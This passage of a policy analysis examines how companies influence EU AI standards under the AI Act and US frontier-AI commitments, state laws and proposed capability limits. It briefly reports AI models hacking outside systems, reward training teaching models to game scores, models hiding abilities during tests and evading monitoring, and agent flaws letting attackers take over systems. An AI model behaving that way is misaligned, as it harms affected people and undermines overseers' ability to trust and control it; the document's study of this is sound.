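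Companies probably have the most influence during drafting, when experts speak for themselves and their employers rather than for a country. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, draws on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting. One of them, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first text, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change.

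Anyone may comment during the public enquiry, but only national bodies vote, and larger countries' votes count for more. Each national body works out its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members. Four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions have a right to take part and receive EU money to do so, but cannot vote.

They can still influence the drafts before the vote. The European Commission noted in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry that Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the drafts on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC's experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements.

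The Commission has seven observers on JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They explain the law and point out problems that would stop the Commission from citing a draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Drafters have good reason to listen to these officials, because a standard that the Commission refuses to cite gives companies no legal protection.

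The Commission plans to assess the finished standards with its own staff and its research centre. For earlier standards it used the consultancy EY, which works for several technology companies and has people on JTC 21. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that EY would not assess the AI standards.

### What a seat costs

An expert who wants to join normally has to pay a membership fee to a national body and cover travel and hotels. The time required is a greater burden than these expenses. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation said that following the meetings and collecting her organisation's feedback was a full-time job. Someone from another non-profit waited nine months to get access to the documents. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote standards.

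The European Commission pays for part of this through grants. It gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000 and the trade union confederation €366,000, while Small Business Standards received €1.65 million. The Commission says EU funding mostly offsets these groups' costs, but Corporate Europe Observatory says it is often insufficient. Both could be right, because the money covers standards of every kind, and a group may break even overall but still be unable to afford a second AI expert.

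Small companies have the same problem. Robert Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 European AI firms for *European AI Standards* (2025), and the firms said that large companies had an advantage over small ones in this process. Treating "industry" as one side and the public as the other would therefore be misleading, since a start-up that makes medical software may have less say than ANEC does.

A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. Büthe and Mattli's survey suggested that European manufacturers have an advantage in product standards because they know their national bodies well. The interviews weaken that argument for American companies with offices across Europe. One expert had seen people from seven countries express very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it turned out that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier,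 who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen experts from different countries defend comments from their shared employer.

Companies may also be able to pay consultants to represent them in countries where they have no office. Consultants do not have to disclose whom they represent. Participants at a JTC 21 meeting hear only a speaker's name and country, so a small delegation might not notice that several speakers have the same client.

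Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. In February 2024 the Irish standards body and Microsoft hosted a plenary meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that national bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue, and that a university hosted the next plenary, in Bath. The venue probably matters much less than who leads the delegations.

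Under the rules, a head of delegation must present the position the national committee agreed on and may not substitute their employer's. But one JTC 21 expert said a delegate could still influence others through tone, by abstaining in a way that gets everyone else to object, or by asking for clarification at the right moment; voting records would not show this influence.

The membership of the national committees therefore matters as much as that of JTC 21. Industry made up more than half of the French AI committee and civil society 4%. On the Dutch committee, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. Only two of the 89 members of the British committee, which still takes part in European standard-setting, came from civil society.

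### Two headcounts that disagree

Nobody has published a full list of JTC 21's members with their employers. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about one another's identity or affiliation. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness that November. Two attempts to count the members reached opposite conclusions about whether business is in the majority.

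Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who said they were on the committee or whom others described as members. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory did not place the other 29 in any of these categories.

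The other count comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that, according to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It did not give the number of replies or the share for each category.

The difference could come entirely from how each count treated consultants. Many consultants work alone or for small firms, and might well describe themselves as independent. If the 29 unclassified people in the campaigners' sample all came from outside business, 65 of the 143 members would be non-business, or 45%. If seven of the 24 consultants also ticked "independent", the total would rise to 72, a majority. If all 24 did, it would rise to 89, or 62%.

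Response rates could have the same effect. In a hypothetical committee of 220 experts, 120 come from companies and consultancies, so business has 55% of the seats. If 50 of those 120 and 60 of the other 100 answer a questionnaire, 55% of the replies come from outside business. Such a difference in response rates is plausible, because people who worry about representation are more likely to answer a survey on diversity, especially one from a task group led by a trade union confederation.

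The LinkedIn sample is incomplete and may be biased. The Commission put the real membership at more than 200, so the campaigners found at most about 70% of it, though the membership could have changed between the two counts. The campaigners saw no reason to assume a bias in who advertises membership, but consultants have more reason than civil servants to mention JTC 21 on their profiles, because it can win them clients. The sample may therefore contain too many consultants.

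In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", although it had no official figures. It has not explained whether the membership changed after that or only the method of counting. The figures also come from the two sides in a dispute, since the Commission was answering a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory. Business probably had a narrow majority in early 2025 if consultants count as business, but the evidence is weak.

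As with the Commission's expert groups, even a precise count would not measure influence. It would also not capture the voting, because national bodies cast the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee, while most European companies had only one. A company with four people can attend four working groups that meet on the same day, so the number of people each company sends may matter more than the overall percentage.

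### The case for having industry in the room

The European Commission defends industry's central role. Turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes people who know how companies build AI systems, and companies are the main users of the specifications. A drafter who has never tested a commercial system could easily write a requirement that nobody can meet.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the standards bodies to adopt rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would bar AI providers from JTC 21. That is a good argument against banning people with a commercial interest, but a weak one against requiring them to disclose it, because the committee could publish who employs its members without excluding any company engineers.

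The Commission's defence is more convincing for engineering questions, such as how to keep a usable log of what a system did, than for questions about how much harm is acceptable. Article 9 of the Act requires the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions to be "acceptable". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has pointed out that requirements like this are often ambiguous. An engineer can measure how often a recruitment tool wrongly rejects women, but expertise in AI does not qualify anyone to decide what rate is tolerable.

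Standards committees often avoid such decisions by writing rules about process. A standard may require a company to look for bias in its data, record what it finds and take steps to reduce it, without limiting how much bias may remain. Shrishak warned that a company could meet every requirement and still sell a harmful system. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said that many stakeholders preferred standards based on best practice over enforceable requirements, and that a focus on process tends to make outcomes harder to enforce.

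### The international standard that the Commission refused

Companies did not always get their way. JTC 21 did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations should manage AI, although doing so could have saved it a lot of work. CEN and CENELEC often adopt standards unchanged from ISO and IEC, their worldwide counterparts. One expert who sat on both the European and the international AI committees told Corporate Europe Observatory of "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's duty on quality management.

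The companies had a legitimate reason to want this. A firm that sells in fifty countries would rather follow one standard than several, and may already have paid to comply with the international one. They also had a head start, because the Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 was also editing the corresponding work in JTC 21.

The European Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable. The standard deals with risk to the organisation, while the Act deals with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a recruitment tool unfairly rejects 2,000 applicants, almost none of whom will ever find out or sue. A manager could reasonably rank the small risk to the company below the risk of losing a customer, but the risk to the applicants is large and doesn't depend on how likely they are to sue.

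Another reason, according to Hallensleben, was that ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation and its processes while the Act covers products. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what fitted and write the rest itself. In the 2025 request, the European Commission wrote that AI standards should not rely on international ones unless those are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach.

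This is good evidence that the Commission can stop a text that large companies want. The Commission could cite a specific mismatch with the law, and it controlled whether companies would get the presumption of conformity. Without either of these, its objection would have been much easier to ignore.

But the refusal applied to only one standard, and companies can still influence European texts through the international committees. In autumn 2024, more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 were highly similar to ISO/IEC ones. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven of the international texts, and six of them represented companies. Europe's publicly funded interest groups have no automatic right to attend the international committees, so they may not see a text until its main ideas are in place.

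### Why the standards are late

CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024 and missed their first deadline of April 2025. On 23 June 2025, the European Commission issued a new request with a deadline of 31 August, less than ten weeks later, which they also missed. The Commission had asked for progress reports every three months, so the first regular report would have been due after the deadline.

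JTC 21 seems to have been working to a different date from the one in the request. In September 2025 it told national officials that the new deadline was August 2026 and that it expected to deliver the first standards in the second half of that year, according to the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The August 2026 deadline was much more realistic than the one in the request.

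The committee told officials that the standards were late because they were technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting standards. These explanations are believable, though the committee was unlikely to blame its own members in a presentation to governments. The last one also suggests a trade-off, because people from charities and universities make the committee less dependent on industry but are often the newcomers who need time to learn how it works.

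The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 added to the delay by holding up work on quality management for more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Some of its interviewees suspected that large technology companies were deliberately slowing JTC 21 down because they preferred to keep the work at the international level.

No document or named witness shows that any company deliberately delayed the standards. Companies had a motive if they expected late standards to delay the law. Stalling would also be easy, because a committee that works by consensus has to deal with objections, and those made to stall can look just like sincere ones. But companies also had something to lose from delay, since a provider without a standard has to work out for itself how to comply. A simpler explanation for the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is that the companies wanted that standard and kept arguing for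 it.

In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then give final comments on each draft before the public enquiry. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

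The boards also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if national bodies approved the draft at the enquiry. JTC 21 would then address comments from the enquiry only in the next version. For example, a consumer group might comment that a draft on risk management left out children. If national bodies approved the draft anyway, companies could rely on the incomplete version from the time the Commission cited it until JTC 21 finished a revision. The first standard, EN 18286, still had a formal vote, so this shortcut does not seem to have affected it.

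The small group may produce more coherent drafts than a meeting of a hundred people could. But choosing from experts who are already active favours organisations that can afford to take part. CEN and CENELEC said they had consulted the publicly funded interest groups about the decision, but they did not announce the drafters' names or employers.

### The postponement of the high-risk duties

The Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late. European Parliament Research gives 29 May 2026 as the adoption date, but the text in the Official Journal records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the duties were originally due to start.

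The US government pushed for a pause in spring 2025, and in July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause. Both requests came after CEN and CENELEC had reported serious delays, so they cannot explain why the standards fell behind, though they may well explain why the EU responded by moving the dates.

The Commission could have considered writing its own common specifications, but it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to at that stage and might issue guidance instead. The European Parliament and Council then listed the lack of standards, common specifications, guidance and national authorities among their reasons for the postponement. The Commission was therefore partly responsible for the gaps used to justify the delay.

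There was still a reasonable case for delay. Without standards, a large company can hire lawyers and consultants to interpret the Act, while a small one may have to guess or stay out of the market. Applying the rules on time could therefore have hurt start-ups more than the companies that lobbied hardest. The lobbying probably succeeded because the overload was real and gave governments a respectable reason to agree to a delay.

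The postponement will have effects beyond 2028, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin can generally stay there without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. For example, a company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 could keep selling new copies of the same version for years without complying. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from the first sale. Companies with a finished product therefore have a reason to launch it before the deadline, and each further delay would exempt more products.

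Some critics of the postponement think the Act is already too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it overregulates high-risk systems and that the omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes while giving Brussels more time. On this view, companies needed a simpler law rather than a delay.

### What a standard for frontier models would face

The first high-risk standard took nearly three and a half years from the original request to citation. If the Commission made its first request for frontier models in January 2027 and the work took as long, the first standard would be cited in mid-2030. JTC 21 has more experience now and might be faster. But a test that was state of the art when drafting began could be useless by the time national bodies voted on it.

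The shortage of independent experts would also be worse for frontier models than for high-risk systems. Many companies build high-risk systems, and many people outside the technology industry understand data protection or discrimination law, but far fewer outsiders know how frontier models behave before release. If five people end up writing the standard, most of them could easily work for the developers or depend on them for access to the models.

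JTC 21 could at least start from the code of practice instead of a company's internal policy, which would help people who want to keep the code's rules on outside testing. But companies could use the drafting to reopen requirements they had failed to remove from the code, and the presumption of conformity would give them more reason to try.

Some parts of the code would be hard to turn into a standard. The European Commission plans to check AI standards against criteria, including that tests should be reproducible and that requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. The code relies heavily on skilled testers with enough time, because finding a model's dangerous capabilities still takes judgement. A committee that applied the criteria strictly might choose a fixed set of questions that any laboratory can repeat, even if a good tester would learn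 more without a fixed set. The criteria do leave some room, since EN 18286 sets requirements for how a company is run, but the Act itself required those.

Governments could postpone the high-risk duties without taking away protection already in force, because those duties had not started when the standards fell behind. A company that stalled a standard for systemic-risk models, however, would still have to comply with Article 55, which already applies, and would probably face questions based on the code. It would therefore gain less from stalling, unless it preferred the code to whatever JTC 21 was likely to write.

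## The United States: standards agreed between government and developers

Europe's first AI standard took nearly three and a half years to develop. The US government has asked its largest developers for much less and given them much less time. In September 2026, six companies promised to put controls on their most capable models. Their first minimum standards are due by the end of January 2027, and each company seems free to write its own.

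### What the companies promised

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a deliberately light-touch, one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and board oversight. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the companies agreed to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models. Alignment here means whether a model does what its developer intends.

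The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The table follows the list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The last column gives examples of what the announced commitments leave open.

| Commitment | Deadline | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
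| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | What the auditor may see, and when the audit must end |
| Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | How fast the company must carry it out |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | What counts as the minimum |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | 31 January 2027 | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

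The White House used the phrase "minimum internal standards for internal controls", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That wording suggests that each company sets its own standards, and the announced commitments give no agency the job of approving them. One company could set a minimum standard that a monitor checks every action its AI agents take, and another could set its minimum at one action in a hundred.

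The companies also choose and pay their auditors. Companies listed in the United States pay their financial auditors too, but since 2002 a public board has inspected the audit firms, and it can punish bad work. The White House has announced nothing similar for AI. The companies also had only four weeks to hire an auditor, and providers had told the drafters of the EU code that qualified evaluators were scarce.

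The terms of an auditor's contract may matter as much as the choice of auditor. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust. An auditor under the accord might not even get METR's right to disclose the redactions.

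Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In October the task force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. But they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

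Existing law might cover some breaches. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps to lead the task force (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), can sue companies for deceiving consumers. It might be able to sue a company that falsely advertised a clean audit, but probably not one that openly set itself a low standard.

It is hard to say who shaped the accord because no drafts are public. The signatories did not all want the same thing from it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done, according to Basu. The final text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which fits either view.

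Fifteen companies made similar voluntary commitments to President Biden in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House (2024). Biden's executive order on AI built on those commitments, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. A company that spends money to keep such commitments can't be sure that the next president will hold its competitors to them.

### Testing by the government

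The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical guidance but cannot enforce it. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models. The center began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025.

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the institute access to major new models before and after their release. The agreements are voluntary, and the center cannot block a launch. In 2025 its researchers used this access to find two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. A group without a working relationship with OpenAI might have found the flaws later, or not at all.

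NIST also has more open ways of working. In 2024 it launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups, whose members contribute expertise but don't vote on its guidance. It also publishes drafts for anyone to comment on, and more than 70 experts commented on its first draft about preventing the misuse of powerful models. The second draft, in January 2025, added advice for developers that release their models openly and gave more weight to the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do without it. Both changes suited open developers, but they were also reasonable, and researchers can at least look up who asked for them in the public comments.

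The federal testing scheme that followed a June 2026 executive order provides no such record. Companies can give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but the order does not let the government approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials reviewed the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August, as Goryachev (2026) writes in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a post on a personal blog. Companies may submit a model up to 30 days before release and get protection for their intellectual property. The threshold for models to qualify is classified.

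In September a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). One reason to keep the threshold secret is that publishing it might show attackers which capabilities worry officials most. It is much harder to see how attackers would benefit from knowing how the government protects developers' intellectual property. For now, outsiders can't tell whether the four companies asked for changes to what they were offered.

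### The developers' own forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes papers on subjects such as what a company's safety framework should contain and how to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Its members also share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

No official text is known to have adopted one of the forum's papers outright, but the papers can gain legal weight indirectly, without the forum lobbying state officials. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to explain how they build "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks. A paper agreed by six of the largest developers is an obvious candidate. If the forum recommended two weeks of testing for a certain risk, a developer could cite that as the consensus,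 and a California official who wanted four weeks would have to explain why the experts were wrong.

### What state laws leave to each developer

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble SB 53.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
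|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train | Broadly the same companies |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities | The developer | The developer |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
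| Who can change the detail | The legislature, on yearly advice from the state's technology department | A new office in the financial regulator, by regulation |

California's SB 53 has a compute threshold ten times the EU's, so it covers fewer models. The law relies heavily on each developer's own safety framework. The developer must publish one and describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors and secures its models. The law sets no minimum standard for any of this. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says SB 53 trusts companies to design their own risk practices and gives public bodies the means to check their claims.

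SB 53 is stronger than the accord because a developer that violates its own framework breaks the law. But this also rewards vague promises. A developer that promises 15 days of testing before every major release violates SB 53 if it once tests for only 12, while the state would struggle to prove a violation by one that promises "appropriate" testing and tests for two days. The maximum penalty is also only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

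If a company copies its accord standards into its California framework, the state's attorney general can enforce what was previously only a moral commitment. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise keeping the two documents separate.

Both laws were stricter at an earlier stage. A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors removed the requirement shortly before the final votes. New York's legislature had passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Hochul's amendments removed the ban and cut the fines. Technology companies had lobbied hard against the New York bill, so their influence is probably part of the explanation. Hochul also wanted a common standard with California, and SB 53's sponsors had their own reason to be careful because California's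 governor had vetoed a tougher bill in 2024.

Much of the detail in California is still unsettled, including how specific a framework should be, which companies the law should cover and how the state should sort through incident reports, all of which Ziosi and co-authors list as open questions. The people who know enough to answer them often move between the state, research groups and the developers. One co-author of the Carnegie report now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but they make it likely that officials and companies will come to see these questions in similar ways, which is what Kwak meant by cultural capture.

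Courts may also supply some of the detail. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but Duball reports that plaintiffs in a class action over a hack by OpenAI's models have cited the law. They argue that developers cannot use a model's autonomy as a defence.

### Which measure decides which models a limit catches

The accord does not limit how capable a model may be. In late November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on such limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested perplexity as a measure.

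Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training, and lower values are better. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, the losses are 0.69 and 1.39, and the average is 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to that average, here about 2.8, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 2.8 equally likely options.

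*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal that developers not cross a given limit until their ability to monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. The article reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of around 0.76.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be. Loss also reflects gains from better algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred loss to compute for this reason but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

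Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, reproduces figures for four OpenAI models that show the problem. The index in the table is Anthropic's measure of overall capability. The two limits are invented. One bars any model with a loss below 0.89, and the other bars any model that scores above 140 on the index.

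| Model | Loss | Capability index | Loss limit (0.89) | Index limit (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Barred |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Barred |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Barred | Allowed |

The limits give different results for three of the four models. The loss limit bars GPT-4.5 but allows o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. A developer under a loss limit could keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that this might be the more dangerous path. Rewarding results can teach a model to get high scores in ways its developer did not intend.

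Developers could also manipulate the number. Suppose a model's losses on a passage total 100. The average loss is 1.0 if the developer splits the passage into 100 tokens, but 0.8 if it uses 125 shorter tokens and the total stays the same. A rule could fix this by measuring loss per character. The choice of text is harder to fix, because each company tests on its own private code and the results are not comparable. A common test would have to stay secret, or companies could train on it. NIST's center could hold such a test, but The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier.

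Kaplan's reply criticises a simpler proposal than the one Pachocki made, which was for limits based on loss together with other measurements, and their positions are closer than the headlines suggested. Kaplan would track overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people worry about, but they require more judgement, and a company could also game a capability index by training for its tests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk staff. That access would help with any of these measures, provided the evaluators could publish more than METR could.

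There is no good evidence that either company picked its measure for commercial advantage, and both gave rivals useful information by publishing their curves. Still, two developers are shaping this debate with data that only they hold. If a government adopts a limit, it will probably choose from measures that developers have already proposed.

### Speed, access and the public interest

The best argument for leaving standards to developers is speed. If the companies keep to their dates, they will have hired auditors about three months after signing the accord. They also have the access and expertise that governments lack. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation but sees open questions.

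The comparison of speed is a little unfair to Europe, because a standard is easy to write quickly when nobody else has to accept it. The comparison also depends on companies following their own rules under pressure. OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times report that Basu describes. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions.

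As with European standards, technical knowledge does not qualify developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. The accord leaves most of that decision to them and lets them choose who checks their work. The studies of US agency rulemaking found that businesses had an advantage even when the agency wrote the rules and anyone could comment.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI, and that it plans to consult developers throughout. The companies' standards are due 12 days earlier. If officials then decide to write federal rules, they will have six finished texts to work from, and a company whose text becomes the first draft will have little need to lobby for changes.

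## Checks on standards bodies: courts, the Ombudsman and the proposed regulation

Under the White House accord, no agency is responsible for approving a developer's safety standards. In Europe, the Commission can refuse to cite a harmonised standard, courts can interpret it, and the European Ombudsman can investigate how the Commission supervises the bodies that wrote it. These checks apply mostly to the finished text or to the Commission, and much less to the drafting, where companies probably have the most influence. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would also change the rules for drafting.

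### How a cracked building made standards part of EU law

James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, used crushed stone from the supplier Irish Asphalt for a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when it meets air and moisture, and the building cracked. The builder sued the supplier, and part of the dispute concerned a harmonised standard for such stone. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU court could interpret the standard, which a private body had written.

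In October 2016 the Court ruled that it could. A harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, partly because the Commission starts, supervises and approves the work. A September 2025 letter from the European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, quotes the ruling's requirement that the Commission subject the standards bodies to "detailed monitoring".

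This helps when a standard is vague. Suppose a standard for frontier models required "sufficient" time for testing, and a business sued a developer over a fault that longer testing would have found. The national court could ask the Court of Justice what "sufficient" means, so the developer's interpretation would not be final.

Interpretation helps much less when a standard is clear but too weak. If the text allowed two days for a test that needs twenty, no interpretation could fix it. Someone would have to challenge the Commission's decision to cite the standard and show that two days was inadequate, and the developers would hold most of the evidence. The cities that challenged the car emissions rule lost because it did not directly concern them, and a court might refuse to hear a charity's challenge for the same reason.

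Parliament and member states don't face that obstacle. Either can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. But they would have to persuade the Commission, which had already approved the standard.

### Free access to the finished text

National standards bodies sell standards, so people often had to pay to read documents with legal effects. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal.

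The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in March 2024. It found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because they were part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must now disclose cited standards on request.

For frontier models, free access would let a university laboratory read a required test and try it on any model it could obtain. But if the test questions were public, developers could train their models to pass. A public standard would therefore probably have to describe the method and leave the questions with a trusted body, such as the AI Office. Outsiders could then criticise the method but would have to trust somebody else's judgement about whether the questions were hard enough.

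### Drafts, minutes and names

Neither ruling settled whether the public may see drafts, minutes or the names of participants. The European Commission argues that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited, so drafts and minutes are not EU law and the 2024 ruling does not cover them. It says it must refuse requests for these documents because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

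The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, read the ruling more narrowly. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the Court "did not take a position" on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Her reading seems right. The Court recognised a public interest in reading the law in force, but there may also be a public interest in knowing who is writing a rule while people can still change it.

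The commercial argument is also stronger for drafts than for lists of the experts' employers. A company that could get a nearly final draft for free might not buy the standard, but no company would treat a list of employers as a substitute. The Commission had also cited data protection earlier, which is a fair objection to publishing names. The standards bodies could avoid most of that problem by publishing the number of experts each employer has on the committee instead of names.

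A legal victory might still not produce any documents, because the EU's access law covers only those that an institution holds. In August 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that the responsible department did not receive JTC 21's agendas and minutes directly and held nothing showing the experts' affiliations. Yet five officials in the AI Office's compliance unit can open the committee's folders on an online platform. A court could reasonably be asked whether the Commission "holds" what its officials can read there, but an applicant must first ask the Commission to reconsider, and Corporate Europe Observatory did not.

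Drafts are easier for the Commission to obtain, because the law already requires standards bodies to send it any draft it requests. JTC 21 has also done more than most committees to inform the public. It has a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. These give outsiders a general picture of the work but don't show which company proposed a clause.

Early access to drafts would be especially useful for frontier model standards because there are so few independent experts. A committee could easily have none who knows about a particular risk, such as a model hiding its abilities during a test. If the draft were public, a specialist outside the committee could point out a flaw in it.

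### The Ombudsman's inquiry

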